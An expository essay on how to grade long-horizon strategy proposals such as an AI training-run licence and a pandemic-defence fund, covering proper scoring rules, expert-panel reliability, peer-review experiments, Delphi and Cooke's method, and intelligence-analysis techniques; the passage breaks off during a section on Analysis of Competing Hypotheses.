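# How to Score Strategy Proposals When the Outcome Is Decades Away

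## Why can't a strategy proposal be graded by its results?

A strategy proposal recommends a course of action for a government, a funder or a whole field of research, such as a treaty on AI or a plan to lower the risk of pandemics. People judge it by its effect on large, distant outcomes. Macrostrategy is the study of which broad courses of action most affect humanity's long-run future. It matters in practice because a foundation or ministry that can't pay for everything has to rank its options, and that takes some kind of score.

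Medical researchers can score a drug by its results. They give it to some patients, withhold it from others, and later count how many in each group recover. Nobody can do that with a treaty whose benefits would take thirty years to appear, so researchers have tried substitutes: expert panels, fixed procedures borrowed from intelligence analysis, tests against imagined futures, forecasting tournaments, schemes that score forecasters against one another, betting markets and, more recently, AI graders.

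Two made-up proposals illustrate the problem. Proposal L is an international licence for the largest AI training runs, the computations that produce AI models. No company or government could start a run above an agreed size without permission. Proposal D is a fund for defences against engineered pandemics: early-warning laboratories, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that factories can produce quickly. Supporters expect each proposal to reduce the chance that a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2060, which at today's population means more than 800 million people. A critic could answer that L would drive dangerous training into secret facilities, or that research paid for by D would teach attackers something. The dispute is therefore about whether each proposal would raise or lower the risk, as well as by how much.

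### The answer arrives in 2060

A government that has to decide on L in 2027 won't learn the outcome for more than thirty years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, and the questions that resolve soon have a debatable connection to the long-run risk. For example, anyone could check by 2030 whether forty countries had signed L, but the licence could get all forty signatures without changing the danger.

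The delay also harms the judges' own judgment. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right and can adjust, but someone who grades AI treaties never gets that correction. Karger and colleagues point to earlier work by Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, in which people whose feedback came late made stronger and more theory-driven forecasts. This was especially true of "hedgehogs", Tetlock's name for people who explain most things by one big idea. Old predictions can't easily replace the missing feedback. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, reports that most of them can't be compared with a simple baseline method.

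### Only one history happens

Suppose the world adopts proposal L in 2027 and reaches 2061 without a catastrophe. Whether L deserves any credit depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody will ever observe.

David Rhys Bernard, then a doctoral student, distinguished state forecasts from impact forecasts in a Manifund funding request, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*. A state forecast is a prediction of what the world will be like, such as "There is a 10% chance of the catastrophe by 2060." An impact forecast is a prediction of the difference an action would make, compared with not taking it, such as "D would cut that chance by two percentage points." Funders need impact forecasts, but Bernard notes that almost all research on forecasting has dealt with state forecasts.

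Karger and colleagues write the impact as a subtraction:

impact of a policy = P(catastrophe without the policy) − P(catastrophe with the policy)

The result is an absolute reduction in risk, so a funder can compare L with D, in total or per dollar, even though one works through AI and the other through biology. However, only one of the two probabilities can ever be checked against a real outcome. A randomised trial gets round this by giving the drug to some patients and not others, but L would cover the whole planet at once, leaving no comparison group. Comparing the years before and after adoption doesn't help much, since governments might adopt L because AI had become more dangerous, which would confound the comparison. Karger and colleagues therefore ask forecasters to imagine that a policy takes effect immediately with all else constant. This makes the question cleaner, but they concede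 that the answers are "counterfactual claims that can never be objectively resolved".

### A quiet 2060 is weak evidence

The outcome of a strategy arrives too late, and there is nothing to compare it with. Even if someone could see the outcome today, it would be weak evidence about the proposal, because the catastrophe is unlikely to begin with, and whether it happens once carries little information about a small probability.

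Karger and colleagues use an invented case in which a biosecurity policy lowers the chance of extinction by 2100 from 10% to 8%. Applied to Proposal D and the 2060 outcome, those numbers mean a 92% chance of avoiding the catastrophe if D works and a 90% chance if it does nothing. Someone who starts out 50% confident that D works, and then sees no catastrophe by 2060, should become about 50.5% confident. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, though still far from decisive. It should lower that person's confidence to about 44%, because there is an 8% chance of one even if D works.

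We can observe only one world, either with the fund or without it, but an experimenter would need roughly 3,200 worlds with the fund and 3,200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Scoring the probability

Since a single outcome can't grade the proposal, one might grade the people who make predictions about it, over many questions. That needs a formula for scoring a probability. The most common is the Brier score, after a 1950 paper that *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) cites as an early source for the whole approach. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Karger and colleagues use a version that runs from 0 to 2, so their numbers are twice as large.)

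The attraction of the Brier score is that honesty pays. Take a forecaster who believes that an event has probability p and reports q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1−q)². With probability 1−p it doesn't, and the score is q². The forecaster therefore expects

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q²

which rearranges to (q−p)² + p(1−p). Nothing the forecaster reports can change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. So the best report is the true belief, and the expected cost of shading it is the square of the distance. For a forecaster who believes 30%, the options look like this:

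| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

A formula with this property is a proper scoring rule. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) calls the rule strictly proper when the honest report is the only best one, as it is here. The squaring matters because, if the score were the plain gap between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 by saying 30% and 0.30 by saying zero, and would do best by pretending to be certain.

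A proper score rewards honest forecasts only on average, which limits its use for rare events. A forecaster who believes the 2060 catastrophe has a 10% chance expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting zero. But if 10% is right, there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens, and then the forecaster who said zero gets a perfect score while the honest one gets a penalty of 0.01. It takes many questions for the better forecaster to come out ahead. The incentive to report accurately is also very weak near zero. Someone who believes 1% and carelessly reports 0.1% adds only 0.00008 to their expected penalty. For this reason, Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score for questions about extreme risks. It is also proper, and it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible that then happens.

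Some scholars would go further and drop properness for such questions, arguing that underestimating a threat to humanity is a much worse mistake than overestimating it. Karger and colleagues disagree. They would collect honest probabilities first and let policymakers weigh the two kinds of error, because a rule that rewards exaggeration would make forecasters less credible. Their approach seems right for comparing L with D, since inflated risk estimates would favour whichever proposal had the more frightening story behind it.

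None of this tests the impact forecast. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 8% if the world adopts D, but one thinks it would be 9% without the fund and the other thinks 30%. If the world does adopt D, only the 8% can be checked against what happens. Both forecasters will therefore receive the same score in 2060, even though one thought the fund cut the risk by 1 percentage point and the other by 22.

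### When graders agree and are all wrong

If proposals can't be graded by their outcomes, people have to grade them, and it is easy to confuse the reliability of their grades with their validity. Reliability is how closely independent graders, or the same grader on two occasions, agree on a proposal's score. Validity is how well the score tracks the proposal's real effect. A panel that always gives treaties 3 out of 10 and funds 8 out of 10 is perfectly reliable, but its scores might be unrelated to the proposals' real effects. A second panel can check reliability in an afternoon, whereas checking validity requires ground truth, an observed result to compare the scores with, which is scarce when outcomes are decades away.

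The usual remedy for unreliable judgement is to average several people's scores, but how well this works depends on the kind of error. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models each judge's score as the true quality plus a bias that stays with the judge and noise that varies each time. Noise, such as the error from one judge reading L's enforcement chapter too quickly, tends to cancel across a panel. With twelve judges, the average has 0.29 times the noise of a single judge's score (one over the square root of twelve).

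Bias cancels only to the extent that the judges' biases differ. If k judges have biases with correlation ρ, Arbuzov shows, they remove bias about as well as

k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

independent judges would. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 are worth 12/10.9, or about 1.1 independent judges. A thousand of them would still be worth only 1.1. The 0.9 is an assumed value, chosen for judges with very similar training, and real panels may do better. But the shape of the result doesn't depend on it: above zero correlation there's a floor, and recruiting more of the same people never gets below it.

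A shared bias is an error that most graders make in the same direction. Twelve AI governance specialists grading Proposal L, for example, may have read the same few books, worked at the same few institutes and picked up the same opinion on whether great powers keep their treaties. Shared information also biases the average, even when it's accurate. If all twelve read one influential report on compliance, the average counts that report twelve times and each person's private knowledge once. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) notes that the resulting bias doesn't shrink as the crowd grows. The scores cluster tightly and the panel appears confident, but a reader who sees only the average can't tell whether the panel is right or shares an error.

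### Skill without feedback

Another option is to find good strategists and trust them, but this is harder than it sounds, as Neel Nanda explains in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*. Nanda works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Audiences at his talks kept asking him big-picture questions about AI and, in his view, took his answers far too seriously.

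Nanda argues that people get much less feedback in strategy than in empirical science, where researchers find out when their experiments fail. Strategists extrapolate from past trends and reason by analogy about things nobody has seen, and it can be hard for them to notice when they are talking nonsense. Nanda suspects that some researchers do very well when feedback is plentiful and much worse without it, forming a bad view of the strategic picture and keeping it because they never see strong enough evidence against it. Strategy also requires knowledge that research careers don't select for, such as how governments behave, what AI companies can afford, and which lab is likely to get where first. He concludes that research skill is moderate evidence of strategic skill (his summary says "weak") and far from sufficient. He considers ground-breaking work stronger evidence, particularly when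 someone has done it more than once.

This is one experienced person's observation, not backed by measurements, and it probably fits some fields better than others. A historian of arms control also gets slow and ambiguous feedback, but may have had more practice at thinking without quick, clear results than someone who runs ten experiments a week. Nanda advises learning many people's views and forming an overall picture from them, but he also remarks that people's opinions often come largely from the people they talk to most, which is the shared bias problem again.

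Poor reasoning may not be the main cause, though. People who work on AI safety still disagree about whether the field's efforts so far have made the world safer or have sped up the technology they were worried about. Perhaps that's because they lacked the right concepts. Or perhaps politics is chaotic, and the fate of something like L depends on an election, a scandal or who happens to be in the room, in which case even the most careful strategist couldn't have predicted it. Politics may instead follow laws we haven't found yet, since the motion of the planets also looked arbitrary until Kepler found its laws. But some systems really are chaotic, and nobody has shown whether politics is one of them.

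*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) examines whether poor forecasts of social events result from weak methods and data or from something unpredictable in the events themselves. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, separate epistemic error, which more knowledge could remove, from aleatoric error, the randomness that would remain. They report that predictions from social surveys have been poor, while newer work with administrative records and even children's autobiographical essays is starting to reach high accuracy. Some of the error that looked like chance was therefore due to missing data. But those studies had data on thousands of people's lives, and no comparable dataset exists for AI treaties.

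If most of the uncertainty about L is epistemic, meaning that more knowledge could reduce it, better graders and methods will produce better rankings and are worth funding. If most of it is chance, even excellent graders will often favor the proposal that turns out worse, and a wide gap between the scores of L and D should arouse suspicion.

### What is left to measure

Karger and colleagues suggest trusting a measure that doesn't use outcomes only after it has been shown to reduce noise, reduce bias or predict things people can check. Four kinds of measure are available before 2060. The first is how closely graders, or separate teams of forecasters, agree in their judgement of L. The second is the quality of the reasoning, including whether L's supporters have stated their assumptions, addressed the evidence against them and considered how the licence might fail. The third is accuracy on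 nearer questions, such as how well D's supporters predicted last year's outbreaks. The fourth is the price in a market where traders bet on the catastrophe and the organisers cancel every bet unless the world adopts the proposal.

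## How far do expert panels agree, and does agreement mean they are right?

A foundation that wants to score L and D this year will probably ask a panel of experts. It might send both proposals to seven people, with a rubric that lists the criteria and describes what earns each mark. The experts mark alone, perhaps meet to discuss and revise their marks, and the foundation combines the results into one score for each proposal.

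*Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) explains roughly how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores grant applications. Three reviewers each read an application and mark it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), once overall and once on each of five criteria such as significance and approach. The panel discusses only the better half of the applications. After the discussion, the three reviewers announce their final marks, the other members mark in private, and the score is the average of all the marks, times ten.

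The choice of average affects how much one dissenting grader counts. Suppose seven graders give L marks of 7, 7, 6, 7, 8, 6 and 1 out of ten. The mean is 6 and the median, the middle mark, is 7. The median protects the score from a grader who is careless or biased against treaties, but the person who gave the 1 might be the only one who noticed that nobody could detect a secret training run.

### Two committees, the same papers

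The most direct way to test whether panels agree is to give two of them the same work. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has done this twice. In 2014 its program chairs sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have differed on about 37%.

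The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, when the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of them, against 35% expected by chance. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because they count as agreement 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%, against 39% expected by chance.

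The committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees also reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers, so nobody on either committee would have had any reason to doubt the result.

Grant reviewers agree less about strong applications than weak ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. This is a problem for funders, who usually want to pick the best few proposals out of many decent ones. Part of the gap arises because the fundable scores covered a narrow band, so a small difference could push an application out of it. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often than the others.

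### Judging work that nobody has done yet

A grant application is closer to L or D than a finished paper is, because the graders have to guess what will come of it. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists mark 48 NIH applications, with about 26 reviews per application. They measured reliability from 0 to 1, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from who marked them. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2. Reaching 0.5 would take twelve reviewers, or 17 to 21 for the Significance criterion, which is the closest to what a strategist cares about.

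All 48 applications eventually won funding, some after revision, so they may have been more alike than a normal batch, which would lower the reliability. The most extensive recent evidence shows slightly higher reliability. For *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer and from 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of a panel of about three to five reviewers.

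Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that if a funder corrected for every reviewer's habitual harshness or leniency, disagreement would fall by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, likewise conclude that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed the application than on the research in it. One of the team's researchers told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was self-consistent but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

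Some panels do agree. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European Union research grants, found very high agreement between experts, even before they met. It suggests that this may be partly because the applications were generally strong. If so, the result is less encouraging, because graders who give almost everything a high mark will agree without telling the proposals apart. One of the Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam, had the smallest gaps between reviewers but also the lowest reliability, because its marks hardly varied. If every expert on a panel gave both L and D a 7, they would agree perfectly, but their scores would not help anyone choose between the two.

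### Marking the reasoning

A rubric should help raters agree, and the US intelligence agencies have a detailed one. After the 11 September 2001 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required the agencies to adopt standards for good analysis, such as explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested whether people could apply these standards consistently. Fifteen raters, all with or studying for postgraduate degrees in the humanities, trained together for two hours on sample reports. Each then marked the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using eight of the official criteria.

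A single rater had a reliability of 0.37, which is poor by the usual convention but higher than that of single grant reviewers. Averaging the scores of three raters raised reliability to 0.61, six raters to 0.77 and fifteen to 0.90. When Marcoci and colleagues dropped one criterion, on the use of charts and other visual information, three raters reached 0.76, about the same as six raters using the full rubric.

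The raters weren't intelligence analysts, and each problem came with all the information needed to solve it, unlike a real dispute about L. The bigger limitation is that raters can mark a report's accuracy without knowing whether its judgement is right. Under the criterion "Makes accurate judgments and assessments", they record whether the judgement is unclear, conditioned or unconditioned. Marcoci and colleagues treat whether good marks go with accurate reports as a separate question to test later.

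### How many graders are enough?

The numbers in these studies rise with the size of the panel in a predictable way. Suppose each mark consists of a part that all graders share and a part peculiar to the grader. Scale the marks so that their total variance is 1. If the marks of any two graders have a correlation of r, the shared part has variance r and the peculiar part has variance 1−r. Averaging k graders leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the peculiar part by k. The reliability of the average, R, is the shared part as a fraction of what remains:

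R = r / (r + (1−r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k−1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With r = 0.2, a typical figure for a grant reviewer, ten graders give R = (10 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. For Marcoci and colleagues' raters, with r = 0.37, the formula predicts 0.78 for six raters and 0.90 for fifteen, almost exactly what they measured.

Rearranging the formula gives the panel size a funder needs. Researchers often call a reliability of 0.75 good, and reaching it takes 3(1−r)/r graders. That is 12 graders when r = 0.2, and between 8 and 14 at the four Norwegian funders. Forscher and colleagues' figures imply that r was only about 0.08 for their NIH applications, so a panel would need 36 graders.

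The Spearman–Brown formula counts everything the judges share as signal, including their shared errors. If every grader of L wrongly believes that great powers keep their treaties, that belief raises both r and R and makes the panel look more reliable. The formula is r times the one Arbuzov uses for judges with correlated biases, but Arbuzov assumes that what the judges have in common is error.

Suppose half of the variance that graders share comes from the real quality of the proposals and half from a common error unrelated to quality. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the panel's average and real quality under that assumption.

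| Graders | Reliability (r = 0.2) | Correlation with real quality if they share no error | Correlation if half of what they share is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The one-half is made up, and nobody knows the real figure for proposals like L. A panel's own marks would look the same in both columns. Going from 10 graders to 100 makes a panel much more reliable but, if the graders share that much error, only slightly more accurate.

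### Do the marks track anything real?

Reviewers can agree because they all rely on something easy to count. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. The committees' decisions would be consistent but wrong. Something like this may happen with real grants. Forscher and colleagues found that, of all the criteria, their reviewers agreed most on the quality of the applicant, and suspect that the reviewers were counting publications and earlier grants. A panel on AI treaties could do the same by favoring proposals with better-known authors.

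Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence could check whether reviewers' scores had predicted citations. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the two was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace to other journals and conferences, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

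Citations are a rough measure of a paper's worth, and a correlation is harder to find among papers that have all met the same standard. But a funder choosing between finalists also has to compare proposals that have all met the same standard. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports a similar result for grants.

This suggests using panels to reject weak strategy proposals and being much more cautious about how they rank the good ones. Even that is a guess based on panels in science, where citations arrive within a few years and reviewers have spent their careers learning what other scientists like. Nobody has had equivalent practice judging plans to prevent a catastrophe by 2060.

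### What happens when the panel talks

Discussion should make a panel more accurate because members can share facts that others lack, such as that a monitoring technology in L doesn't work yet. But it can also spread a mistake, or the preference of the most senior person in the room.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate these effects. They divided 42 experienced NIH reviewers into four panels and drew the applications from one pool of 25. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. After discussion, average agreement rose from 0.09 to 0.67 within panels but fell from 0.23 to −0.05 between them.

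If discussion had led the panels towards the truth about each application, they should have moved closer together, but they moved further apart. Only twelve applications were discussed by two or more panels, so it is uncertain how much agreement between panels fell. But the members of each panel would have left thinking they had reached a sound consensus.

In one taped meeting, all three reviewers of an application had announced a 4 when the chair remarked that the panel had raised "pretty serious concerns". One reviewer changed her mark to 5, and the other two immediately did the same. In another meeting, a reviewer moved from 5 to 3 after a colleague praised the application, and said he had been too harsh. Both changes may have been improvements. The meeting rules also add pressure to conform, because members who want to give a mark outside the three reviewers' range have to say so.

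Larger experiments also give little evidence that discussion makes panel scores more reliable. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before reviewers read the authors' replies and discussed the papers in writing, and 0.586 afterwards. The Marie Curie paper notes that earlier studies of larger grant panels found that discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that people may converge because of authority or group pressure, without gaining any information.

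In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested the pressure to agree with a group. People who heard several others give the same wrong answer about the length of a line went along with it about a third of the time. They did so much less often when they could write down their answer in private.

The foundation should collect marks before any discussion and keep them. These first marks show how much the graders agree independently, which is the r in the Spearman–Brown formula. Comparing them with the final marks shows what the discussion changed, and each grader can write a sentence explaining why. A move from 7 to 4 is more useful with a reason, such as "the monitoring technology doesn't exist", than without one. These steps won't correct mistaken beliefs the graders already held.

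### The Delphi method

The Delphi method tries to let experts exchange reasons without social pressure. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank that worked for the air force, developed it in the 1950s. The experts never meet, and only the organiser knows who said what.

Suppose an organiser asks seven experts by how many percentage points L would reduce the chance of the 2060 catastrophe. In the first round, they send in their estimates with reasons: −1, 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 8. The expert who answered −1 thinks L would increase the danger. The organiser reports back that the median is 1 and that the middle half of the answers runs from 0 to 3, and asks the two experts outside that range to explain themselves. The one who answered −1 writes that L would drive training into secret facilities. The one who answered 8 thinks that inspectors could easily find the computer chips.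 In the second round, everyone reads both arguments without names and either keeps or changes their estimate. The organiser repeats this until the answers stop changing much, usually after two to four rounds, and reports the last median with its spread.

Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one, and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. But seeing the median still puts some pressure on panellists. Someone who sees that six colleagues disagree may move towards them because those colleagues probably know something, or because writing another defence is tedious. Experts with unusual views may also drop out between rounds, which narrows the spread of answers even if nobody has learned anything.

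Convergence within a Delphi panel is poor evidence that the panel is right, for the same reason as in the NIH experiment. A better check is to run two Delphi panels that don't communicate. If both begin with scattered estimates and end near 1, the arguments probably led them there. If one settles on 0 and the other on 4, the result depends on which persuasive argument happened to come first.

### Cooke's method

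Delphi gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studied how engineers use expert opinion about the safety of things like nuclear plants, devised a method that gives more weight to experts who do better on a test.

The organiser starts by writing test questions with numerical answers that the experts don't know and can't look up. For L, the organiser might ask how many states ratified a particular arms treaty within five years, and for D, how many doses of a new vaccine the factories delivered in their first six months. Each expert answers each question with three numbers, chosen so that they think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.

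The organiser then counts how many true answers fell in each of the four gaps. Over 20 questions, an expert who judges their own uncertainty accurately should have about 1 true answer below their lowest number, 9 between the lowest and the middle, 9 between the middle and the highest, and 1 above the highest. Suppose expert A's counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1, and expert B's are 5, 5, 5 and 5. B was overconfident, because half of the true answers fell outside B's ranges when only a tenth should have.

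Cooke turns this into a calibration score. If s is the observed share in each gap and p the expected share, the mismatch is

I = Σ s × ln(s/p)

and for N questions the organiser compares 2N × I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The result is approximately the probability that an expert with accurate uncertainty would do at least this badly by luck. It is 0.97 for A and 0.00014 for B.

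An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how narrow the ranges are compared with a broad background range. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Even if B's ranges scored twice as high as A's for narrowness, B would get about 0.03% of the total weight. An expert's weight drops to zero if their calibration score falls below a cut-off, which the organiser usually sets where the combined panel would do best on the test questions. The organiser then asks the real question in the same form and averages the experts' probability distributions using their weights.

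Weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions with known answers partly addresses shared error, which Spearman–Brown can't correct. If most of the panel overestimates how quickly states join treaties, their answers about past treaties should show it, and the few who don't overestimate will count for more. But with ten or twenty questions luck still matters, and the method often gives most of the weight to one or two people. The organiser also has to find test questions that resemble the real one, and no one knows the answer to any question of the form "how much did this treaty reduce the risk of a global catastrophe?" Whether accuracy on the test questions carries over to questions about the distant future is a separate empirical matter.

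### Panels that have graded AI governance

Neither of the best-known attempts to collect expert judgements on AI safety practice weighted the experts' answers by how well they did on a test. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that the Centre for the Governance of AI sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. It contained 50 statements about what companies should do if they are trying to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Of the 51 experts who replied, 98% at least somewhat agreed that these companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit their models, restrict how people use them, and have testers attack them to find weaknesses.

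That is far more agreement than grant reviewers reach, and it spans people with different employers and interests. But it's easy to agree that a company should do something when the question doesn't mention what it would have to give up. The respondents also didn't have to say how much each practice would lower the risk. A panel could likewise agree that the world should have both L and D without helping the foundation choose between them on its budget.

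Marks are more demanding. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from an organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades nine companies in six domains. The July 2026 edition had seven graders:

- Stuart Russell, computer scientist at Berkeley
- David Krueger, machine learning researcher in Montreal, who initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI
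- Sharon Li, computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison
- Tegan Maharaj, who studies responsible AI at HEC Montréal
- Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, a youth organisation that lobbies for AI regulation
- Robert Trager, a specialist in international governance at Oxford
- Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and sent it to the graders. The graders gave letter grades on the American scale, and each grader decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+ and 0 for an F, and averaged them first within each domain and then across domains.

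| Company | Overall score | Risk Assessment | Existential Safety | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

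The companies' grades range widely, from C+ to F. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can tell how far the graders differed about any one company or calculate their reliability. If they agreed only as much as grant reviewers do, with r = 0.2, seven of them would have a combined reliability of about 0.64. Some domains had fewer graders, because each grader covered only the domains that matched their expertise. I would trust the gap between Anthropic and Mistral and ignore the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

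The harder objection is that whoever chooses the panel determines its answer. The institute chose the graders, the domains and the indicators. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Existential Safety makes up a sixth of the overall score, and someone who thought extinction unlikely would give it less weight. The institute looked for graders without conflicts of interest, which guards against bias from people the companies pay but not from people who have already campaigned against those companies. The institute acknowledges in its report that graders' backgrounds shape their judgements.

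Still, the objection applies more strongly to the level of the marks than to their order. A panel of people who worried less about AI might move every company up a grade and leave Anthropic first and Mistral last, since publishing a safety framework looks better than not publishing one from most points of view. With L and D, even the order could change. A panel of arms-control scholars and a panel of virologists might each prefer the proposal they understand, and both would have high reliability under the Spearman–Brown formula, because it only predicts how well a panel would agree with another from the same pool of people.

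The foundation could test whether the ranking depends on the choice of graders by asking the critics of L to choose a second panel, as long as both panels mark independently and publish every individual mark. If both panels ranked D above L, the choice of graders would be much harder to blame. If they disagreed, the foundation could find out which assumption divided them before spending any money.

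## Do structured analytic techniques improve judgement?

When two panels rank L and D differently, the cause may be an assumption that nobody on either panel wrote down. Intelligence analysts face the same problem when they judge what a foreign government intends, often from scraps of evidence, and a wrong assumption can survive several drafts unnoticed. To catch such errors, agencies use structured analytic techniques, fixed procedures for writing out the steps of a judgement so that analysts and their colleagues can check each one. The reforms that set the agencies' standards for good analysis also required analysts to use these techniques. If the techniques make judgements more accurate, a foundation could ask its graders to use them on L and D, or mark proposals on how well their writers used them.

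The CIA published an official guide, *A Tradecraft Primer*, to help analysts cope with incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) describes the three kinds of technique in the official scheme. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments explicit, contrarian techniques challenge the prevailing view, and imaginative techniques, such as brainstorming, help analysts think of possibilities they would otherwise have missed.

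### Questioning a plan

A key assumptions check is a diagnostic technique in which analysts list everything that must be true for their conclusion to hold. For each assumption, they ask what supports it, what would follow if it were wrong, and whether it has stopped being true. One CIA assessment that Artner and colleagues read did this for four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement, and recorded the analysts' confidence and disagreements about each. For L, one assumption is that the most dangerous AI models will keep coming from the largest training runs. If researchers find ways to get the same abilities from smaller runs, a licence based on the size of the run will miss those models.

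In devil's advocacy, a contrarian technique, one person argues against the group's conclusion, whether or not they believe the argument. Someone on D's panel might have to argue that the fund's research would help attackers more than defenders. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which it didn't necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already held. Perhaps hearing someone argue the other side as an exercise makes a group feel it has dealt with the real objections.

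In a pre-mortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, everyone imagines that the plan has already failed and writes down, alone, why it did. A member of L's panel might write that one large country left in 2034 and the others followed. Because the exercise assumes failure, people can mention it without seeming disloyal. But a longer list of ways to fail doesn't show how likely any of them is, and none of these three techniques produces a score.

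### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) sets out the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a technique that does produce a ranking. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, thought his colleagues tended to pick the answer they suspected and then look for support, without noticing that most of the evidence they found fitted other answers equally well.

L depends on what governments do after they sign it. An analyst who wants to know how one government will behave over the next ten years could use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which has eight steps.

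The analyst first lists the possible answers, preferably with a group of people who have different views. Here the government might keep to the licence, cheat in secret or leave the treaty openly. Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, advises keeping a hypothesis until some evidence contradicts it, even if nothing supports it. This matters most for secret cheating, since a government that hides a programme well leaves little evidence of it.

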